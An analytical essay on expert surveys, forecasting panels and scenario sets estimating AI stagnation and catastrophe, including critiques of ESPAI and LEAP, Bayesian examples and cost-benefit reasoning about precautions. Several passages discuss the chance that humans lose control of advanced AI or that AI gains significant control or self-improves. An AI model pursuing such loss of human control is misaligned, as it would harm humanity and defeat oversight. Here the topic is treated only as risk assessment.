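Surveys are the main source of probabilities for AI's worst outcomes, and the answers depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question. Estimates of stagnation have the same problem, and far fewer surveys collect them.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI research venues. It found working email addresses for 18,459 people and offered each of them $50 to take part. Of these, 2,778 (15%) responded.

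Each person saw a random selection of questions, some of which came in several versions to test whether the wording changed the answers. The survey defined human-level AI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of those asked about it gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines. The other half gave the chance of having them within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, with the 50% date 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

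Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their average forecast reached a 50% chance only in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view and were reacting to the wording of the question. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers to both questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range summarizes what the researchers believed more fairly than either date alone.

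AI Impacts asked about extinction in three ways:

| What might cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The second row is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in disaster, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so chance may explain part of the difference, but naming a cause probably also made the outcome easier to imagine.

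In a separate question, researchers assumed that human-level AI would exist and divided 100% between five long-run outcomes. On average they gave 23% to "extremely good" and 9% to "extremely bad", for which the example was human extinction. The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%. Few respondents were purely optimistic or purely pessimistic. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

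These answers are now three years old. The next survey took place in 2024, and AI Impacts published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle describes the future the researchers expect as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even the 2024 answers predate AI's mathematical breakthroughs of 2026.

### Whether the sample or the wording inflates the risk

The most common complaint about ESPAI is that 85% of the people invited did not answer. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently.

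In *FAQ*, a reply to the survey's critics, Grace says a 15% response rate is normal or high for a survey of this size. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have left in annoyance at the extinction questions. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those respondents are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction.

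This reply rules out the possibility that a few activists produced the result, but not a small bias, which would be enough to move the median. On long-run outcomes, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for both groups combined would fall below 5%. A difference of that size is quite possible, because the share was 48% among respondents with 20 or more years in their field. Even so, a true median of 3% or 4% would be almost as worrying.

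Several researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey's questions in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined to take part. He disliked having to assume that human-level AI will exist, and said that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because nobody had specified how extinction would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who campaign about the dangers of AI. Grace answers that such funding was easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone, and that to reduce bias, AI Impacts spent much of it on paying respondents.

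In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, when people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Perhaps people who write "5%" often mean "unlikely". Grace doubts that this explains the ESPAI result, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and many researchers wrote much more than 5%. She also notes that the effect has been found only once. Her argument is reasonable, but nobody seems to have run the inexpensive test of asking AI researchers the "1 in X" version.

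AI researchers gave a different impression when a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them what worried them most about AI, without suggesting any answers. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers, "our survey suggests not". Grace replies that only 4% of the people invited to that survey responded. The two results are also compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. So the answers are good evidence of what researchers think about most, but not of how likely they think the worst case is.

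### How the Forecasting Research Institute built its panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began LEAP in June 2025. It invited people it considered leaders in their fields and has sent them new questions roughly every month. The panel started with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also asks 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

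Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can track how individuals change their minds and score their accuracy once the outcomes are known. But LEAP's experts are a chosen group rather than a sample, so their median does not represent any wider profession.

In its opening round, LEAP described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. The results, as first published, gave a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of rapid progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, develops cures for cancer on its own and does years of research in days or weeks. The 28% was not the experts' estimate of the chance that AI would fizzle out, although many readers took it that way.

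### The two faults in the 28%

The survey's "slow" scenario still involved substantial progress, and there was no option in which AI stayed roughly as it was in 2025. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the scenario in full. By 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write a literature review on almost any topic as well as a capable PhD student, and it can make a three-minute song as good as a major label's. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.

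One of the LEAP report's writers replied that panellists had to choose the best-matching scenario, so anyone expecting less than "slow" progress would still choose "slow". Some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. The critic answered that offering such an ambitious scenario as the minimum could raise everyone's expectations. Measuring that effect would require a second version of the question, with a true standstill as the lowest option.

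The "slow" label looks even stranger in light of later events. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to hard problems, and scientific breakthroughs come almost entirely from people. Since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that no longer describes mathematics well, four years before the scenario's date. Household robots have not kept pace, so a panellist classifying 2026 would find a mixture of scenarios.

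The other fault was that the institute reported the answers as probabilities, although LEAP had asked what percentage of its panel would choose each scenario in a 2030 vote. The institute plans to hold that vote because nobody can measure objectively whether progress was "slow", and the vote allows it to reward accurate forecasters.

Suppose one panellist is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid. A second sees a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and a 77% chance that no one does. Both can answer 23%, because that is also the average share the second panellist expects, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". If the second panellist reported the most likely share instead of the average, the answer would be 0%.

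The critic compared this with an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. With help from the blogger titotal, the critic persuaded the institute, which changed its report by early December 2025. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will call progress rapid. The institute made the same change to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

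"Slow" was the closest option both for people who expected AI to stagnate and for people who expected steady but unspectacular advances. So even if the shares were probabilities, 28% would be closer to an upper limit on the experts' estimate of stagnation than to the estimate itself.

### LEAP's update in 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports the LEAP panel's answers to questions asked between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question, repeated from the summer of 2025, was how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. The panel answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century") and agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium"). Level 10 is for changes as large as the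 rise of humans.

Experts now gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving 30% for lower levels. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average hardly changed. Nearly three-quarters of the panel moved by less than one level.

The 30% is the closest LEAP comes to a current estimate of the chance that AI will disappoint, but it includes outcomes in which AI's effect is as large as that of credit cards. The scale also measures only the size of the effect, not whether it is good, so the 11% for level 10 could cover both a golden age and a catastrophe.

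LEAP also asked about human-level AI, defined as a system on sale that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

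The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it applies only if such a system arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives the overall chances:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches one half only in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it multiplies medians, and the median respondent on one question may not be the median on the other. The superforecasters gave a date of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' date, although the superforecasters had generally expected less from AI in 2025.

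One of LEAP's other forecasts already looks too slow. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people eight hours. By early May, the record at that success rate was tasks of about three hours. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest trend for tasks that models complete 50% of the time, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026.

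### Groups chosen in other ways

People who have chosen to work on AI risk give much higher estimates of catastrophe than others do. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. They know the arguments better than most researchers do, but many entered the field because they already found the danger convincing. The survey can't separate the effect of their knowledge from the effect of this selection.

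In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a Harvard University event on the subject gave even higher estimates. Before the event began, they answered a question adapted from ESPAI, and their median was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The wording differed slightly and the answers came more than two years later, but most of the difference probably reflects who decides to attend such an event. Statements by individuals are subject to a similar selection effect. CBS News (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher saw a chance of more than 10% that AI "could kill all humans". This was news because the researcher worked at Anthropic and a colleague had just resigned over similar concerns.

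People who choose a career in AI may believe in its potential more than others do, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions this selection bias as a reason to distrust early dates for human-level AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at the leading AI companies took the idea of explosive growth more seriously than academics did. LEAP, which had far more participants, found almost no differences between its industry experts, computer scientists and economists, but its questions were mostly about adoption and benchmarks. Researchers in industry and academia may therefore disagree more about what happens after AI can do AI research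 than about the years before.

Experts who agree that AI is dangerous often worry about different dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025–2030. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%. Experts most often picked weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). A survey only about extinction therefore leaves out much of what experts mean by harm from AI.

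The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts how they expected AI to be developed and governed by 2035. They disagreed about most things, but more than 80% expected fragmented governance, and only 5% thought domestic regulators and courts would keep up with AI. These answers are relevant to how well governments would handle a dangerous AI system, but they don't give a probability that one will appear.

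Researchers' preferences may have shifted too. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The difference is large, but the 2023 question was about AI in general, so a researcher who wanted faster progress then could also have wanted a pause on the most advanced systems.

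### Dates that moved later and then earlier

In the second half of 2025, several forecasters who had expected human-level AI very soon moved their forecasts to later dates. After GPT-5, Greenblatt, who had thought a much larger jump was possible, lowered his probabilities for the earliest dates. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, but by November he was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.

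Forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive moved earlier again in 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that human-level AI might be five to ten years away. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that he now expected it within two to three. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel began 2026 thinking that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

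Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, changed his forecast less. For more than a decade he had given roughly even odds of human-level AI by 2028. According to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026), he has raised that to a provisional 65%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), which Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for the automation of all work was 2040.

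Legg and Erdil could both be right, because Legg's "minimal AGI" is a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can do, which is a much lower bar than automating every job. Still, Erdil, the cautious one in that debate, gives a date a decade earlier than the 2050 of LEAP's median expert. The subject is a main interest for Patel's guests, as it is for the Harvard audience.

These forecasters changed direction twice in about a year, which suggests that they put a lot of weight on the latest models. New models are real evidence, but anyone who can foresee that the next disappointing release will push their dates back, and the next impressive one will pull them forward, should adjust less to either. If these forecasters had taken the whole trend into account, their dates would have moved less both times.

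### Scenarios that include stagnation

Most explicit discussion of stagnation is in sets of scenarios, not surveys. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak published an early set, *Five Worlds of AI*, in 2023. In "AI-Fizzle", progress stalls, and AI still matters but disappoints, much as nuclear power did. The other four worlds assume that progress continues, and differ in whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form and whether the outcome is good or bad. The worst, "Paperclipalypse", ends in human extinction.

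This arrangement separates good outcomes from bad ones only when AI does not fizzle. But a technology can disappoint and still do harm. In their own comparison, nuclear weapons remained as dangerous as ever after nuclear power fell short.

The OECD's four paths to 2030, published in February 2026, explicitly include stagnation, but the OECD does not sort them by how much damage AI does. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) calls its stagnation scenario "Plateau". Only the British Government Office for Science pairs slower progress with serious disruption, in the Open Frontier scenario of its June 2026 set, though that scenario is not strictly stagnation.

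None of these four sets gives probabilities. Scenario planners usually leave them out because they want a government or company to check its plans against every scenario, and readers may skip one labelled "10%". Another reason is that a detailed scenario is unlikely to come true in every particular, even if it is broadly right. If a scenario has five independent details, each with a 70% chance of occurring, the chance that all five occur is only 17%. LEAP avoided this problem by asking which scenario would match reality best, but then had to decide who would judge the match, which led to the question about votes.

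When planners leave out probabilities, readers supply their own. One stagnation scenario out of four can seem to imply a 25% chance of stagnation, and one out of five a 20% chance, although the number of scenarios reflects only how the planners chose to divide up the future.

### The weight on each outcome

| Source | Weight on stagnation | Weight on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 (AI Impacts) | No figure; 50% that human-level AI is not feasible by 2047 | Median 5% or 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment, depending on the wording |
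| LEAP, 2025 | Experts expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow" for 2030 | No figure from this question |
| LEAP, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 30% for an effect smaller than electricity's by 2040 | No figure; the scale does not separate good from bad |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | No figure | Median 25% by 2100 |
| Harvard event audience | No figure | Median between 40% and 60% |
| Aaronson and Barak | One world of five, no probability | One world of five ends in extinction, no probability |
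| OECD | One path of four, no probability | Not a separate path |
| Government Office for Science | Progress slows in two scenarios of five, no probability | AI gains significant control in one of five, no probability |
| CFG | One scenario, no probability | No probability |

No row has a usable probability in both columns. The closest figures to estimates of stagnation also cover modest progress, and the people who estimated the probability of extinction did not estimate how likely AI was to stall.

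Combining rows does not fill the gap, because the separate probabilities of stagnation and of extinction or disempowerment do not determine how likely the second is if AI stagnates. Suppose, for illustration, that stagnation has a 28% chance and extinction or disempowerment a 5% chance. If the two never occur together, the risk of extinction or disempowerment is zero if AI stagnates and about 7% if it does not. If extinction or disempowerment happens only when AI has stagnated, perhaps because people misuse existing systems, the risk is about 18% if AI stagnates and zero otherwise.

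A better survey would ask each person for the chance that AI stagnates, and for the chance of serious harm both if it does and if it does not. It would define stagnation by measurements, such as scores on a fixed set of difficult tests, so that nobody would have to vote on whether it had happened. It would also ask about harms smaller than extinction, which are the most likely to occur without further progress. ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes instead tells respondents to assume that human-level AI will exist.

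## Weighing stagnation against serious harm

No survey links the chance of stagnation to the chance of serious harm, so forecasters have to connect the two themselves. Many start by arguing that people overhyped AI before, so today's forecasts deserve less confidence.

### The argument from past hype

In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier forecasts of what AI would soon do were far too optimistic.
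2. Today's forecasts share whatever made the earlier ones wrong.
3. A technology that people have overhyped will probably disappoint for good.
4. If AI disappoints, it will not do serious harm.
5. Therefore today's forecasts, including the warnings, deserve little weight.

Early predictions of when human-level AI would arrive were badly wrong, but recent forecasts have been too optimistic mainly about when AI would replace workers. This record is a reason to expect job losses later than predicted, but not a reason to discount every forecast about AI.

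Today's forecasts only partly resemble the early ones. The founders of AI had almost no measurements to go on, whereas forecasters can now extrapolate from years of data on capability, cost and revenue. Those trends could break, but forecasters who had relied on them would have made a different mistake from the founders'. The incentive to exaggerate is at least as strong as it was, because far more money depends on the forecasts.

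Hype is weak evidence that AI will disappoint in the long run, since investors also expected too much of railways and the internet, and both technologies still spread. The claim that AI would be harmless if it disappointed is even weaker, since existing models can already break into computer networks.

Even a justified discount does not reduce a forecast to zero. If events that forecasters call 40% likely happen only half as often as they say, the corrected forecast is 20%, which is still a high probability for a serious harm.

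Dismissing forecasts too quickly is also a mistake. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits he did this in an article he wrote as a journalist in 2015. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he had distrusted any argument that required a lot of imagination. He now gives much more weight to the people who were worried about AI then, though he still doubts their boldest forecasts, such as economic growth of 30% a year. A weakness of this approach is that he chose whom to trust after they turned out to be right. He mentions that similar speculation by the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, went badly wrong. He also now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which pays for work on AI risk.

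### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster who wants a number from history gets very different answers from different sets of past cases.

| Reference class | Record | Estimate for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hyped technologies | Roughly 30 in 100 slump and never recover | 30% chance of permanent disappointment | The counts are rough, and most of the technologies are unlike AI |
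| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity and the internet all spread widely | Close to 0% | Technologies earn the label by succeeding |
| Earlier AI booms | Two out of two ended in a slump | 75% chance of another slump | Only two cases, and the field recovered from both |
| AI since 2012 | 14 years without a lasting stall | 21% chance of a stall by the end of 2030 | A single case that has not ended |

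The estimates in the last two rows come from Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to get a probability from very few cases. Under the rule, if something happened in k out of n past cases, the chance of it happening next time is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). For two slumps in two booms, the chance of another is 3 ÷ 4. The last row starts in 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. After 14 years without a lasting stall, the rule gives a chance of 15 ÷ 19, or 79%, that the next four will pass without one.

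The percentages in the table also measure different outcomes. AI could recover from another slump or from a stall in 2029. Only the estimates for hyped and general-purpose technologies concern permanent disappointment, and someone who gave those two classes equal weight would start with about a 15% chance of it.

People tend to choose the reference class that fits what they already think AI is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) divides the policy debate into three camps. Those who consider AI a mirage cite the AI winters and cryptocurrencies, while those who consider it a normal technology cite steam and electricity. The third camp expects AI systems to become powerful actors in their own right, which no earlier technology did. The report advises policymakers to ask which reference class a proposal relies on, because the proposal's supporters often don't say.

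### A Bayesian example

Suppose a forecaster starts from the 30% for all hyped technologies and then considers the evidence about AI itself. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, is simplest with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if AI is heading for permanent disappointment, divided by the chance of seeing it otherwise. These two ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured them:

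- Continued growth in capabilities: 1/3. The forecaster thinks such growth would have a 30% chance if AI were heading for disappointment and a 90% chance otherwise. The ratio is not close to zero because a technology can work well and still find few users, as Concorde did.
- Weak effects on productivity: 1.5. The forecaster thinks these would have a 90% chance if AI were heading for disappointment and a 60% chance otherwise. The ratio is close to 1 because electricity also took decades to raise productivity.

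A 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.429. Multiplying by 1/3 and then by 1.5 gives odds of 0.214, which is a probability of 0.214 ÷ 1.214, or about 18%.

The answer changes a lot with other ratios that a reasonable person might choose:

| Ratio for capability growth | Productivity ratio of 1 | Productivity ratio of 1.5 | Productivity ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 4% | 6% | 11% |
| 1/3 | 13% | 18% | 30% |
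| 2/3 | 22% | 30% | 46% |

The starting point matters just as much. A forecaster who accepts Gartner's view that AI is already in the trough should start from the 60% of slumping technologies that never recover. The original ratios then give 43% instead of 18%.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence more than once. METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's index and the ARC-AGI scores all rose partly because developers began training models to reason. If the forecaster treated them as three independent pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1/3, the 18% would fall to about 2%.

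The estimate of serious harm depends less on the chance of stagnation. With the same invented chances of harm as before, 5% if AI stagnates and 15% if it does not, the overall chance of harm falls only from about 15% to 10% as the chance of stagnation rises from the lowest figure in the table to the highest.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A 10% chance of serious harm does not by itself tell a government what to do. That also depends on what a precaution costs and how much it helps. Suppose a precaution costs C and lowers the chance of a loss L from p to q. The expected cost is p × L without the precaution and C + q × L with it. The precaution is worth taking if

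C + q × L < p × L, or p − q > C ÷ L

To be worth taking, a precaution must reduce the chance of the loss by more than the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss. The table applies this rule to a $10 trillion catastrophe, using invented costs.

| Precaution | Cost | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better security for hospitals and power grids | $10 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| Strict licences for new models | $200 billion | 2 percentage points |
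| A long halt to AI development | $2 trillion | 20 percentage points |

If the catastrophe has a 10% chance and each precaution would halve that chance, each would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points. The security programme and the licences are then worth their cost, but the halt is not. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about policy. The choice also depends on how much a precaution would reduce the risk, since a 10% risk that no policy can reduce does not justify any spending on precautions.

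A government that skips the security programme when it would have prevented the catastrophe loses $10 trillion, which is 1,000 times the $10 billion it would lose by paying for the programme and never needing it. Skipping the halt when it would have prevented the catastrophe is only five times as costly as imposing it unnecessarily.

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, uses the space shuttle Challenger to illustrate the danger of ignoring a warning. The shuttle exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers estimated the risk at around 1 in 100.

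Excessive caution can also kill people. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that overregulation made nuclear power too expensive, and hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution as a result. Regulation was only one cause of nuclear power's decline, but the benefits people give up still belong in C, along with the money governments spend.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

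The rule requires probabilities, but in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has good ones for human extinction. Extinction through AI has no similar past cases to count, as insurers count accidents. There is also no theory of AI comparable to the physics that astronomers combine with records of thousands of small asteroid impacts. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

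Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show whose judgement of tiny risks to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Exaggerating tiny risks worsens a Brier score so little that it would take about a trillion forecasts to identify the better forecaster reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

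Their other worry is that tiny chances of vast losses could justify anything. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of God's existence makes belief rational, because the reward is infinite. The C/L rule has the same problem. If each of 8 billion lives counts as $1 million, extinction is a loss of $8,000 trillion. The $2 trillion halt would then be justified if it reduced the chance of extinction by only 0.025 percentage points. Halving the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would be more than enough.

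Defenders of these estimates reply that governments cannot avoid making them. A government that takes no precautions is assuming that precautions would reduce the risk by less than C ÷ L. Narayanan and Kapoor also make an estimate when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and a reader of their essay pointed out that this claim is uncertain too. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at over 10%. He called his probabilities unstable and subjective, but thought them more useful for productive disagreement than phrases like "significant risk". *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that numbers make forecasters accountable. That is true for forecasts of AI progress, which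 Narayanan and Kapoor accept, but it does not show how to tell a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

A rough estimate of risk can be good enough for a particular decision. A doctoral researcher quoted by Gary Marcus recommends setting the threshold for action before estimating the risk. A measure that halved the chance of extinction would reduce it by 1.5 percentage points on the AI experts' median estimate of 3%, and by 0.19 points on the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the threshold is a reduction of 0.1 points, both groups should support the measure despite their eightfold disagreement about the risk, but if it is 1 point, only the AI experts should.

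In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting ignorance separately from risk. Suppose a die has three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. A single probability, such as 1/3, doesn't show how far apart these two numbers are. Likewise, a 25% chance of extinction could reflect strong evidence that the risk is limited, or almost no evidence either way. Reporting both numbers helps people see why they disagree, but a government still has to choose one number for the C/L rule, and belief and plausibility could lead to opposite decisions.

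The problem of tiny chances also has a partial answer. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is correct. Suppose scientists calculate a one-in-a-billion risk, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their argument is wrong and, if so, a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The overall risk is then about one in a million. Critics objected that nobody can rule out a disaster from dropping a pencil, so this reasoning would forbid everything. But the C/L rule requires a reduction in risk, and there is no reason to think holding on to the pencil is safer.

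The same test is harder to apply to restrictions on AI, because people disagree about whether they would reduce the risk at all. Winter and Bullock point out that AI research would continue in authoritarian countries, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. In response to the worry about tiny chances, Price says that experts' estimates for AI are "very far from tiny". That is true of many published estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject them.

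Price also puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, because being wrong could do so much harm, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Both are guarding against the error they consider worse, a principle Price illustrates with hospitals and courts. An emergency room treats many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid punishing the innocent. A cheap security measure is more like the emergency room, and a ban on publishing models is more like the court.

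### Why the camps disagree about the same evidence

People who expect rapid change think AI will soon automate AI research and then improve itself. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, estimates that this process will start in 2 to 10 years. It calls its disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", because AI's present limits would matter little after it had improved itself in this way. On this view, waiting for evidence of large social effects could mean acting too late.

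Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive slowly and unpredictably. In Thompson's account of their position, new technologies normally create bubbles, displace workers and go through a period of poor safety before regulation catches up. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that chatbots' harmful effects on some users' mental health surprised most people, while a widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation did not happen. They conclude that governments should prepare to adapt instead of trying to predict every harm.

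In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues restated this position when they launched STABL, a non-profit research group. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* classifies views by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's harshest critics, who focus on slowing AI down. Other people see the obstacles but want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform those institutions. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will become the bottleneck, so regulators should look for faster ways to test drugs safely.

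This usefully corrects the idea that slow adoption makes AI unimportant. But the classification is unfair to some people who want to slow AI down, since their reason may be that institutions adapt slowly. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that slowing change can provide valuable time. They support their doubts about self-improvement with a test in which AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers rejected. One test is weak evidence about later models, and they plan to repeat it.

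The two camps disagree less about the next few years than their reputations suggest. In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would soon reach expert level on most existing benchmarks but could still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight. They disagreed about how far benchmark scores translate into real work. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

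A small survey suggests that more evidence about capabilities would not settle forecasters' disagreement about extreme events. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. The AI forecasters gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI could beat researchers at month-long projects, the groups gave similar estimates of 20.5% and 18%. But for every extreme event in the survey, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the AI forecasters' median was over 18% and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Supposing much faster AI progress did not close this gap.

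Bayes' rule explains how this can happen without anyone ignoring the evidence. If both groups see news with a likelihood ratio of 2, an 18% estimate rises to about 31%, while a 0.5% estimate rises to only 1%. Slow productivity growth also does little to help decide between gradual adoption and a later explosion, because people who expect either one predicted it.

### Measures that make sense either way

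A government that can't tell which camp is right can start with measures that would help whether AI stagnates or advances rapidly.

| Measure | If AI stagnates | If AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing weak computer systems | Protects against attacks with existing models | Removes easy targets before stronger models arrive |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Catches dangerous orders, with or without AI | Blocks a step that better advice from AI would not remove |
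| Independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | Exposes false claims and unsafe products | Gives early warning of dangerous or secret progress |
| Keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own | Prevents accidents with unreliable systems | Gives a badly behaved system less power |
| Expert staff in government | Improves purchasing, but much of the work is redundant | Provides skills that take years to build |

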